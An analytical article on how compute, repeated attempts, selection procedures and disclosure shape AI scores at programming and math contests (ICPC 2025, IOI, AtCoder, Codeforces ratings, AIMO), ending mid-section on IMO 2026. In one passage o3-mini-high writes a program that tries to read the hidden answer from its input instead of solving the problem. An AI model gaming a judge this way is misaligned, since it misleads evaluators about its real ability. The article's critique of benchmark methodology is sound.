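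A Lean file also doesn't record the conditions under which the system wrote it. Axiom Math lists 185 minutes for Problem A2 and counts it among the eight solved during the competition, although students have only three hours for each half of the Putnam. The company's cut-off was 16:00 Pacific time, the end of the whole exam, so work on a first-half problem could continue during the second half. Anyone can confirm that the proof is correct, but readers have to take the company's word for the running time and the absence of human help.

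## Compute, attempts and tools: the 2025 programming finals

Programming contests avoid most disputes over marking, because software judges every program. The disputes are about what the system did before it submitted anything.

Companies often say that their systems competed under the same conditions as the humans. Usually this means the same problems and the same number of hours, but a time limit restricts a machine much less than it restricts people. In a five-hour ICPC final, a team's three students have 15 hours of thinking time between them and five hours at their shared computer. If a company ran 100 copies of a model on each of 12 problems, it would get 6,000 hours of work in the same time. (The 100 is hypothetical, since companies rarely publish the number.) The copies also wouldn't have to decide which problems to skip, which is a large part of a team's strategy.

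Other conditions can also differ when an AI system and human contestants get the same number of hours. The system may write thousands of programs and submit only a few of them. It may test its programs before submitting them, or search the web. As at the IMO, it also matters whether the model or an engineer picks which program to submit.

### The ICPC World Finals in Baku

On 4 September 2025, 139 university teams in Baku, Azerbaijan, had five hours to solve 12 problems. According to the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025), St. Petersburg State University won with 11, solving the last of them with two minutes left. The University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University each solved ten, and Tsinghua University took the fourth gold medal with nine. No team solved Problem C.

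Two AI systems worked on the same problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and Google DeepMind's, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten, including Problem C.

| | St. Petersburg | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Programs submitted | 21 | 20 | 17 |
| Time | Five hours | Five hours | Five hours, starting ten minutes after the teams |
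| Computers | One, shared by three students | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Could run code | Yes | Yes, without internet access | Yes |
| Programs written but not submitted | Not recorded | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

OpenAI's total of 20 comes from one of its researchers, Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025). The system's first submission was right on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine. The figure for Gemini is less well sourced. It comes from a comment under jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog post, and the commenter took it from social media posts.

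These submission counts are ordinary by human standards. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign submitted 16 programs for Problem G alone and never solved it. ICPC judges report only the type of failure, not which test failed, so nine submissions would reveal very little about the hidden tests. Another commenter on the Codeforces post worried that a machine with unlimited submissions could use the judge's replies to work out what those tests contained, and then write a program that passed only those tests. Neither system did well by submitting large numbers of guesses, but how many each one made privately is unknown.

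OpenAI used two models, GPT-5, which was already public, and an unreleased experimental model. Both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. OpenAI credits GPT-5 with 11 of the 12 problems. In *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*, Ticong (2025) reports that GPT-5 got these right on the first attempt, but OpenAI claimed that the first *submission* was right. In *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*, Crouse (2025) reports from an interview with Ahmed El-Kishky, a research lead at OpenAI, that both models made multiple attempts.

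The difference matters for judging what GPT-5 could do alone. If it wrote 20 programs for a problem and five were correct, a perfect selector would always submit a correct one, but a user who asked once would get one only a quarter of the time. OpenAI's account shows that GPT-5 could produce correct solutions to 11 problems, but not how often its attempts were correct.

The accounts of the last problem are also hard to reconcile. El-Kishky said that the experimental model solved it on its second attempt, while Rohaninejad counted nine submissions. Both could be right if GPT-5 wrote the first seven. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* adds that no human team solved this problem, which would make it Problem C. That is probably a mistake, because a Codeforces commenter who had looked at OpenAI's results found it suspicious that the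 system had solved C before L, which 138 of the 139 teams solved. If that order is right, C was not the last problem, and G, which only two teams solved, is more likely.

### What "the same conditions" meant in Baku

OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF as the students, and an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs in parallel with theirs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. Ticong says the AI systems also had the same test cases, memory limits and hardware as the students. However, a commenter on Codeforces quoted a statement that OpenAI was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and submitted its programs through a special test environment for AI. Both descriptions can be true if the identical hardware was what the judge used to run the finished programs, not what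 the models used to write them. The commenter suspected that OpenAI had arranged a better starting position than Google. The quoted statement is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't indicate the size of any advantage.

Reporters disagreed on whether the companies had entered. Ticong described an official AI track, while TechSpot wrote that neither company officially entered. VentureBeat's description seems the best. It said the models did not compete alongside the teams but took part under ICPC rules and the organisers' supervision. Neither system appears on the teams' scoreboard, but ICPC judged both systems' programs, though in Gemini's case it vouched only for the judging results.

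OpenAI says its system chose its own submissions and had no special program built around it for the contest. Some readers of the Google announcement wondered whether Google's staff had used Gemini as an assistant, and others read it the opposite way. Lin and Cheng describe an automatic process in which several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and revise their solutions based on all the attempts. They don't say how many agents there were.

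Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time, including penalties, was 677 minutes, compared with Tokyo's 1,116 for the same number of problems, so Gemini would have placed second. The late start doesn't change that placing, because adding ten minutes to each solved problem would raise Gemini's total only to 777.

Gemini solved Problem C in the first half hour. In this problem, a network of ducts carries liquid to reservoirs, and each duct can be open, closed or partly open. The task is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many settings, so a program can't try them all. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority. For fixed priorities, a standard technique called dynamic programming finds the setting with the largest total flow, with each reservoir's flow weighted by its priority.

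By the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, if the priorities add up to one, the highest flow that can be guaranteed to every reservoir equals the minimum of this largest total over all choices of priorities. The largest total is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities, so a program can find its lowest point by repeatedly discarding part of the range of priorities that can't contain it.

Running many agents makes it more likely that one of them has this idea, but an agent still has to have it, and the system has to recognise that it works. Saying that no team solved Problem C slightly overstates the difference, because the 139 teams submitted only four programs for it. Most had evidently used their one computer and five hours on other problems, whereas a system working on all 12 at once doesn't have to choose between them.

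No later ICPC final has been held at which to repeat the comparison. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the next final as 15–20 November 2026, but ICPC now lists it for 4–9 April 2027.

### How much extra attempts are worth

OpenAI published scores for one system under different limits on attempts at an earlier contest, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students. The Baku reports include no such comparison. The IOI's six problems are divided into subtasks, each worth some of the points. Under IOI 2025's *Contest Rules*, a contestant's score on a subtask is the best across all submissions, and the 2024 contest worked the same way. A failed submission therefore carries no penalty, while at the ICPC it can bring a time penalty.

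OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of the company's o1 model with extra training on programming. It competed live and, like the students, had ten hours and up to 50 submissions per problem. It wrote 10,000 programs for each problem (or for each subtask; the paper gives both) and then had to choose 50 to submit.

To choose which programs to submit, the system first wrote 256 random test inputs for each subtask, ran the programs on them, and grouped those that gave identical outputs on every input. This helps because correct programs usually give the same outputs, while wrong ones can be wrong in many ways. The system then ranked the groups using a learned score for the quality of each program and penalties for failing tests. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks. Engineers had designed this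 procedure in advance and tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.

| System | Programs written per problem | Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 50 at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 50 chosen by the procedure | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | Up to 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 1,024 | 50 with the most computation | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. With the normal submission limit, o1-ioi placed just below the middle of the field. The same model would have won gold with 10,000 submissions.

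When a system can submit every program it generates, the official judge runs them all on the hidden tests and keeps the best result, so the system doesn't have to choose. The score of 362 therefore measures how often the system generated a correct program, and the score of 213 measures how often it could identify one. The selection procedure recovered 57 of the 206 points between random choice and submitting everything, or a little over a quarter.

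One would expect numbers like these if right answers were rare. If only one program in 2,000 solved a hard subtask, 50 random submissions would include a right one 2.5% of the time, and 10,000 would include one 99.3% of the time. The larger score is relevant to work where a quick and reliable check exists, since the user can check every candidate. Without such a check, the user has the same problem as o1-ioi and gets something closer to the smaller score.

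OpenAI's next model, o3, passed the gold boundary within the normal submission limit. OpenAI used a crude selection rule, submitting the 50 of 1,024 attempts at each problem on which the model had computed longest. But o3 did much of the checking itself. It often wrote a slow, simple program and compared its outputs with those of its faster one. This checking replaced part of what the engineers had built for o1-ioi. The result is good evidence that the model had improved, though the run took place after the contest. OpenAI reports that the problems were newer than the model's training data and that a search found no copies in it. It doesn't say whether it chose the selection rule before seeing any scores.

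How a system uses its attempts can matter as much as its training. Ginsburg reports that extra training raised a small model's score on the 2025 IOI problems by 161 points, from 130 to 291. A scaffold that repeatedly wrote, tested and revised a varied set of solutions then added 177 points, bringing the score to 468, above the gold boundary of 438.3. In 2026, a larger system from the same project scored 535.4 under the human submission limits, while the top student scored 498.27, so those limits no longer keep the best systems below the students.

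### Two finals at AtCoder

AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, holds World Tour Finals with two tracks. In the heuristic track, contestants write programs for optimisation problems, such as planning efficient routes. Nobody expects a perfect answer, so better answers earn higher scores and there is no "accepted" verdict to mark one as finished. The 2025 heuristic final was on 16 July and had 12 human finalists, according to wes-roth in *OpenAI's Internal Model Almost Wins World Coding Competition*.

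OpenAI's entry ran for ten hours without human help and finished second. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it started strongly, lost the lead, caught up again and was then overtaken by a competitor known as FakePsyho. Its ability to work for ten hours without tiring was not enough to beat the best human. OpenAI sponsored the event and did not reveal which model it had used. The amount of computation it used is also unknown, so we can't tell from this result what more would have done.

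A year later OpenAI entered the other track, for algorithms, in an exhibition match that it again sponsored. This time its system won, solving all five problems and scoring 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model with a small program around it that let it use more computation, and said it had no internet access.

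The timing is more informative than the final score. In tests on earlier contests, the system had typically solved everything in under an hour. Here it solved three problems at about that speed, but after two hours it had failed several times on the other two. It solved one of them after about three hours and the other later. If the contest had lasted two hours, the system would have solved only three of the five problems, though it would still have won, since no human had solved more than one by then.

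### The price of an olympiad score

OpenAI gave no price for its 2025 IMO run, but by 2026 anyone could run a similar test on models with published prices. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models on the 2026 IMO problems. The post is partly an advertisement, because Cline did the test with its own coding tool, which runs other companies' models.

| Model | Score out of 42 | Price |
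|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |

Costs have clearly fallen, even allowing for differences in how they were counted. In MathArena's test on the 2025 IMO, GPT-5 scored 16 points at about $50 for each pass through the paper. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for about $3. MathArena's price included the solutions the model rejected, while Cline's prices leave out the runs Cline discarded.

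The 12-cent gold medal is less certain. Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, but didn't report how many attempts it made. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold boundary of 29. Nine of those points were partial credit on the three problems it didn't solve. Two other language models awarded that credit, with a third to settle disagreements, so it may be too high.

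Keeping the best scores can raise the chance of gold, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the model always solves the three problems on which it got full marks, and that on each of the other three it is equally likely to get its published score or two points less. A single run reaches gold only if the model gets its published score on all three of these, which happens 12.5% of the time. If the tester keeps the best of four attempts at each problem, the total reaches 30 points, enough for gold, 82% of the time.

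Counting the discarded runs would hardly change the conclusion about cost, because even a hundred runs at 12 cents each come to $12. But it would change the conclusion about reliability, since a user who ran the model once might well get a silver-medal score. Cline warns that changes to the prompt, retries and problems at the companies hosting the models can shift scores. It also published the models' solutions, so anyone who doubts the partial credit can mark them again.

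### What a report has to disclose

Two scores are comparable only if each report gives the total computation as well as the hours, including the computation used by copies whose answers were not submitted. Price is a reasonable substitute for computation, although a company can change its prices without changing the model. Each report also has to state how many solutions the system wrote, because OpenAI's 20 submissions in Baku could have come from 20 programs or 200,000.

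Readers also need to know which tools the system had and how its submissions were chosen. If people chose them, or designed the rule for choosing them, the developer should say whether those people had already seen the problems or any scores. A developer who keeps the best result on each problem should also publish the average.

The accepted program shows that a machine could solve Problem C, however much computation it took. OpenAI solved 12 problems and Google ten, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI had the better model in September 2025, because either company may have used many times more computation than the other.

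The most useful reports give scores at several budgets, as OpenAI did for the 2024 IOI. With 50 submissions each, o1-ioi scored 213 and o3 scored 396. With a larger budget, o1-ioi scored 362, which on its own would make the two systems look nearly equal.

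## What an AI's Codeforces rating measures

AI developers often quote a Codeforces rating because it puts a model on the same scale as human programmers. But most models' ratings come from replays of past rounds and depend heavily on how the tester runs the replay. OpenAI reported a rating of 2719 for its o4-mini model in 2025. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured 2116 for the model at its high-effort setting, with one attempt per problem and no tools.

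### From placings to a rating

Codeforces' founder, Mike Mirzayanov, explained the site's formulas in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015). If contestant A has rating Ra and contestant B has rating Rb, the probability that A finishes ahead of B is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A contestant rated 2000 therefore has a 76% chance of finishing ahead of one rated 1800, and a 91% chance of finishing ahead of one rated 1600. A contestant's expected place is one plus the sum of every other contestant's chance of finishing ahead of them. Before one round in 2015, the contestant known as tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7.

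After a round, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating that would have predicted that place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway towards it. Suppose someone rated 2000 faces 1,000 people rated 1600. Each of them has a 1 in 11 chance of finishing ahead, so the expected place is about 92. If the contestant finishes 140th, the geometric mean is about 113. A rating of 1959 would have predicted that place, so the contestant loses about 20 points. A small final adjustment stops ratings from inflating.

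A tester rates a system that has never competed by finding the rating at which its expected place matches its actual place. Suppose a system comes third in a contest against four people rated 2400, 2200, 2000 and 1800. If its rating were 2100, their chances of finishing ahead of it would be 0.85, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.15. These add up to 2, which makes its expected place third, so its estimated rating is 2100. Second place would give about 2360. With several contests, the tester can look for the rating at which the expected places have the same total as the actual ones. A third place and a second place against these opponents give about 2225.

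First place alone gives no finite rating. The expected place gets closer to 1 as the rating rises, but never reaches it.

### OpenAI's replayed rounds

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives ratings from 12 rounds that Codeforces held between December 2023 and August 2024.

| System | Rating | Percentile among human contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
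| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The three ratings for o1-ioi differ by up to 407 points, although the model is the same. The Decoder mistakenly credited one of them, 1807, to o1, whose own rating was 134 points lower.

OpenAI ran the models' programs on the full set of tests, allowed ten submissions per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any submission passed. Human contestants see results only for a preliminary set of tests during a round, so they may unknowingly leave a faulty program in place. OpenAI thinks this made little difference, because the preliminary tests in these rounds are usually thorough and o3 rarely needed many submissions.

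Codeforces also gives more points for solving a problem sooner, so OpenAI had to decide how to score its models for speed. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed submissions. OpenAI then ranked o3 against the recorded human scores and found the rating that best explained its placings. When applied to human contestants as a check, the method recovered their known ratings.

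Using the median was cautious, since o3's real times on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating. Some developers assume instead that a model types infinitely fast, which Zheng and colleagues say adds 200 to 300 points to its rating. For example, suppose 1,000 people rated 2000 enter a round, of whom 30 solve six problems and 300 solve five. A model that solves five problems instantly comes 31st and gets a rating of about 2600. If it solves the same five at the median speed, it comes about 181st and gets about 2260, which is 340 points lower.

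The larger issue with o3's rating is how much computation it took. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,162 programs, and a learned scoring function ranked them to choose ten to submit. In OpenAI's problem-by-problem results, o3 solved 73 of the 102 problems this way. On 27 of those 73, fewer than half of its programs were correct, and on 11, ten programs picked at random would probably all have failed. On one problem rated 2300, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, but the first one submitted passed.

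The rating of 2724 therefore describes o3 together with its selection procedure and a large budget. A single program from the model would have had a better than even chance of being correct on only 46 of the 102 problems. Even with selection, o3 did worse than the best people, who solved more than 85% of the problems in the rounds they entered.

### Two stricter tests

CodeElo, a benchmark released in January 2025, submits models' programs to Codeforces, which judges them with its hidden tests. This avoids the weak substitute tests that outside testers often have to use. CodeElo covered six months of rounds and calculated each model's rating from its placings among the human contestants. OpenAI's o1-mini was rated 1578 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview was rated 1261, while the other models ranked in the bottom quarter of human contestants.

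Zheng and colleagues object that CodeElo uses archived problems, which models may have seen, that its analysis by topic relies on labels supplied by Codeforces users, and that it compares pass rates without adjusting for difficulty. In their own test, o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems labelled "two pointers" and only 37% of those on segment trees, a structure for answering questions about ranges of data. But the segment-tree problems were much harder, and the model's rating was 2495 on them, compared with 1923 on the two-pointers problems.

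LiveCodeBench Pro has 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests up to 25 April 2025. Experts in competitive programming, including olympiad medallists, labelled the problems by topic. The benchmark's team collected the problems during the contests, before solutions appeared online, so models that already existed could not have trained on those solutions. But o4-mini came out in mid-April 2025, after most of the problems were collected, so ruling this out for o4-mini depends on its stated knowledge cutoff of May 2024.

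LiveCodeBench Pro rates a model by which problems it solves, not by its placing in contests. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating, and a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. Starting from an assumption about which ratings are likely, the benchmark finds the rating that best fits the model's successes and failures. The model's speed doesn't affect its rating. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard.

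| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (maximum reasoning) | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 992 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

The zeros on hard problems are consistent with OpenAI's results. In OpenAI's replay, o3 solved three of the 22 problems rated above 3000, but very few of its programs for those 22 problems were correct. With one program for each, it would have solved an average of 0.3 problems, so zero would have been its most likely score.

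The number of attempts also explains much of the 600-point gap between the two ratings for o4-mini. At medium effort, its rating in LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of about 400 points to tools, because OpenAI's version could compile its programs, run the sample tests and check a fast program against a slow one. This may overstate the effect of tools. If OpenAI's figure is for high effort, and ten attempts raise the rating as much at high effort as at medium, the rating without tools would be about 2660, only 60 points below OpenAI's. The team tried no more than three attempts at high effort because each pass through the problems cost about $200.

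### Where the models failed

o4-mini-high's best topics were combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming, where standard techniques and careful derivation help a lot. On these, it performed above the level of a human grandmaster, one of the highest Codeforces ranks. Most models fell below 1500 on game theory, greedy algorithms and other problems that depend on a key observation.

In one such problem, two players take turns painting over pairs of coloured cells, and the program has to determine who wins. The player with more cells of their own colour always wins. If the numbers are equal, only the lengths of the alternating red and blue stretches matter, and the pattern for long stretches repeats every 34 cells. A contestant who spots this can write the program in about twenty lines.

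The models also did badly on problems with many special cases and on interactive problems, in which a program must query a judge program and use its replies. On interactive problems, o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500. For one of them, o3-mini-high wrote a program that tried to read the hidden answer from its input and print it, but the input contains the answer only in a special testing mode. OpenAI left one round out of its replay because an interactive problem in it was inconvenient to grade. Including that round would not have changed o3's rating much, but omitting it removed a type of problem on which related models were weak.

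Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in implementing them. Its programs also failed the sample tests in the problem statement 45 more times, but o3-mini could not run its code before submitting it, so this difference is weak evidence about its reasoning.

### The ratings reported in 2026

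Newer models have done much better in a replay like CodeElo's. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a scaffold for competitive programming, reports ratings of 2700 to 2850 for three models on their own and at least 3000 for the same models in the scaffold. The lowest of these is more than 1,100 points above CodeElo's figure for o1-mini. However, the test used only 76 problems from 12 rounds. The rounds, numbered 952 to 963, were also old, since OpenAI's list dates Round 942 to April 2024 and Round 969 to 30 August 2024. *Solvita* describes them as later than the models' training data, but that requires a cutoff no later than about mid-2024, which would be early for a model in use in May 2026.

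Some of these rounds were also in Division 2, which Codeforces normally limits to people rated below 1900 or 2100. Results against such opponents are a poor way to tell very strong systems apart. Against 1,000 opponents rated 1900, a system rated 2700 would be expected to finish about 11th, and one rated 3000 about 3rd. The 300-point difference in rating therefore corresponds to about eight places, which a little extra speed could account for.

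*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used newer contests, 40 rounds held across both divisions from January to July 2025. It let the model run Python and subtracted the expected penalty for failed attempts from the model's score on each problem. This is fairer than ignoring failures, but the rounds were still eight to fourteen months old when the report appeared in March 2026.

A rating of 3000 is well within the human range, which reaches about 3800 according to Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* page. The system that Ginsburg describes beat everybody at the 2026 informatics olympiad, though the weakest of the later runs with the team's standard method scored slightly below the best student. If a system came first in every Codeforces round, the scale could not measure its ability precisely, because any sufficiently high rating would fit its results. The LiveCodeBench Pro formula would still give a number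 for a system that solved every problem, but that number would depend largely on the starting assumption about likely ratings.

### Contestants who secretly use AI

A replay also assumes that the people in the old standings worked without AI. Codeforces published its *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* on 14 September 2024, just after OpenAI released o1. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem or complete routine code, but they may not give a model any part of the problem to get a solution or ask it to fix a rejected program. The rule first covered only rated rounds, and a later version added unrated rounds whose announcements say the rule applies. Mirzayanov's post was still on the site in April 2026.

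Enforcement is weak. Mirzayanov wrote that Codeforces would still treat matching programs as evidence of cheating unless the code was public before the round. This check can catch two people who submit the same AI answer, but someone who asks a model to write the program differently will probably escape. A reply under the post, apparently from the organisers, admits that in online contests "we cannot enforce all the rules strictly". *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI use among competitive programmers, says that nobody enforces the rule.

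Contestants have a reason to cheat because some technology and trading firms hire partly on Codeforces ratings, according to *Navigating competitive programming in the era of LLMs* (2025). Users such as SirOcylder (2025), in *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, have complained that AI is distorting ratings even in the top division. In March 2026, vn4k wrote in *Enough Is Enough* that detection relied on the community and caught only a few cheaters. These are individual users' impressions, and the amount of cheating is unknown.

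Cheating probably lowers the ratings that models get from replays. A weak contestant using a strong AI finishes far above their rating, so a model that loses to them appears to have lost to someone weak. Honest contestants also lose points. In the earlier example, a contestant pushed from 92nd to 140th lost about 20 points in a single round, with no change in skill. As honest contestants' ratings fall, the same rating comes to represent more ability. Cheating can also raise models' ratings, if people gain high ratings with AI and then enter a round without it.

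Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to about 1900 on recent rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to about 1400. They suggest that setters were choosing problems to defeat AI. Um_nik, who coordinated a Codeforces round, says the site's rules for setters contain nothing about making problems resistant to language models, though individual setters could still do it. The drops could also be due to chance. If only three problems in a round are near a model's level, its rating from that round has a standard error of about 200 points.

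Other sites face the same difficulty. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* announced in October 2025 that the site's ban on generative AI, which exempts translation using a prescribed prompt, would also cover its Grand Contests. In July 2026, AtCoder was considering separate human-only and AI-assisted divisions for its long optimisation contests, according to its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC*.

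Testers who replay Codeforces rounds therefore have to choose between two kinds of contamination. OpenAI's 12 rounds all took place before o1 came out, so strong AI help was rare among the human contestants, but models trained since then may have seen the solutions. A round from last month is new to the model, but some of the human contestants may have used AI. The ICPC and IOI finals avoid this problem because supervisors watch the contestants in person. But each takes place only once a year and has about a dozen problems at most, which is too few for a precise rating.

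## Contests with written rules for AI entrants

Critics of the 2025 IMO announcements wanted contest organisers, not AI companies, to set the conditions and do the marking. Four contests have tried versions of this, but their rules differ in ways that affect how well a score measures AI ability.

| Contest | When entrants get the problems | Computing allowed | Who grades | Do poor scores come out? |
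|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO Progress Prize 3 | Never, because the organisers' platform runs their programs | One H100 chip for five hours | Software | Yes, on a public leaderboard |
| IMO 2026 | After the students' exams | No known limit except time | IMO graders | Only if the entrant publishes them |
| IOI 2025, on site | With the students | No internet; no other known limit except time | Contest software | Only if the entrant publishes them |
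| IOI 2025, online | An hour after the students | No known limit except time | Contest software | Only if the entrant publishes them |
| IOAI 2026 | With the students | Any hardware for the AI system, one chip for the code it submits | Software, then a jury check | Yes, but the entrant can use a pseudonym |

### The AIMO prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize predates the dispute over the 2025 IMO and has the strictest rules. The trading firm XTX Markets funds it. AIMO Prize's *Updates* lists Kevin Buzzard among the prize's advisers, and the credits for its third contest include Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao.

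The AIMO Prize offers a grand prize of $5 million to the first model that performs as well as an IMO gold medallist in a competition AIMO has approved. Until then, smaller "progress prizes" go to the best systems so far. To collect one, a team must publish its code, methods, data and model parameters. This rule keeps out the leading models of companies such as OpenAI and Google, but it lets outsiders rerun a winning system, as Buzzard wanted.

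Entrants upload a program to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, which runs it on 50 new problems. In the third contest, each answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so software could mark it at once and a blind guess would almost never be right. But a system can get full marks for an answer it reached by a faulty argument.

Kaggle scores entries on two sets of problems. A public leaderboard shows how entries do on one set while the contest is open, and a private leaderboard, based on the other, decides the prizes. A team can adjust its program to raise its public score, but this helps on the private problems only if the program has really improved.

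Team Numina won the first progress prize out of 1,161 teams, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). A team from the chip company NVIDIA won the second and, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, gave the money to charity. The scores below come from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a paper by an entrant in the third contest.

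| Progress prize | Level of the problems | Prize for first place | Best score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | Below national olympiad | $131,072 | 29 |
| 2 (2025) | National olympiad | $262,144 | 34 |
| 3 (2026) | Up to IMO | About $270,000 | 46 |

The 46 is the top leaderboard score that Nitarach recorded in spring 2026. The final results changed the order considerably, so the winner's official score may differ. The problems became harder with each contest, so the scores understate the progress. For the second contest, the organisers promised 100 new "AI hard" problems that would need reasoning and not just brute-force calculation (Rute, 2024, *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*).

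Nobody has won the largest sum on offer in these contests. In the first one, the top five teams shared about $254,000 of a $1.048 million pool, and the remaining $794,000 or so was reserved for the first team to score 47 on both leaderboards. Unclaimed money rolls over to the next contest. By December 2025, the reward for 47 had reached $1,589,248 and the best entry in the third contest had scored 38, according to a forum post, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). Another entrant, Nakago (2026), reports in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that no team reached 47.

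The $5 million grand prize also appears to be unclaimed. A gold-level score at the IMO doesn't win it automatically, since AIMO has to approve the competition. In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced another contest, with six IMO-style problems and experts to mark the proofs. Only "fully open" models from three families (OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus) may enter. The developers of such models also publish their training data, so anyone can search it for the contest problems.

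### What one chip and five hours leave out

The contest allowed five hours for 50 problems, or six minutes each, on a single H100, a chip widely used to run AI models. Nitarach entered gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The system made eight simultaneous attempts at each problem and could write and run Python code. If four attempts agreed on an answer, it stopped. Otherwise, it took a vote that gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident.

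Making more attempts on fixed hardware leaves less time for each. Nitarach tried this with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which averaged 31 points with eight attempts per problem. With 32 attempts it scored 26, because the share of correct attempts fell from 61% to 52%.

A trial in March 2025 gives some idea of how much the hardware limit lowers scores. AIMO and OpenAI tested commercial models on the second contest's problems without the Kaggle limits. Given enough computing, the models solved all 50, according to Nitarach, while the best Kaggle entry had solved 34. Part of the 16-point gap probably arose because the commercial models were also better than any the Kaggle teams could use.

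Results for a single model are more informative. Nitarach's leaderboard runs with gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 points. When the organisers gave the model 20 attempts at each of the third contest's 50 private problems, it found the right answer at least once on about 45.5 of them. With 100 attempts, it did so on about 49. To score that high, though, a system would have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

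Nakago describes such problems as easy to guess and hard to verify, and says that voting can lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer on 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer on 40%, the wrong answer will win a vote over a thousand attempts almost every time.

The developers of Nemotron-Cascade 2, a small open model, report a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO. On AIMO's problems, the model did worse than gpt-oss-120b at every number of attempts the organisers tried, from 1 to 100. The IMO score could still be accurate, since that contest requires proofs and the developers chose how much computing to use. But the announced medal was a poor guide to how the two models would compare under common rules.

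AIMO's rules leave one large weakness, which is that scores depend partly on luck. Nitarach submitted the same system 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Two runs of one system would therefore typically differ by about 2.4 points, so a gap of a point or two between teams means little. Nitarach estimated that each run had a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more. A team that submitted this system 42 times, the total number of submissions Nitarach made, would have had a 91% chance of scoring that high at least once.

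The private leaderboard corrects for these inflated scores, which probably explains part of the final reshuffle. Luck can still decide the winner, because many teams had access to the same high-scoring public program, whose results varied a lot from run to run. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams entered a system like this, about four would reach 45 points, and a steadier system with a better average would have almost no chance of beating them all. Teams that want the prize money therefore have an incentive to make their systems more erratic, even though users would want steadier ones.

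Some of the variation came from a rule that systems receive the problems one at a time in random order, so a program had to divide its time without information about later problems. Nakago suggests showing all the problems at the start. Averaging five final runs for each leading team would also help, cutting the typical difference between identical systems from 2.4 points to about 1.1. This would take 25 hours on one chip per team.

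### The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai

In 2026 AI companies could submit their systems' proofs to the IMO for marking. The deadline fell after the students' exams. According to RedNote, the Chinese social-media company also known as Xiaohongshu, nobody could intervene while a system was running, and the answers went to the organisers for grading.

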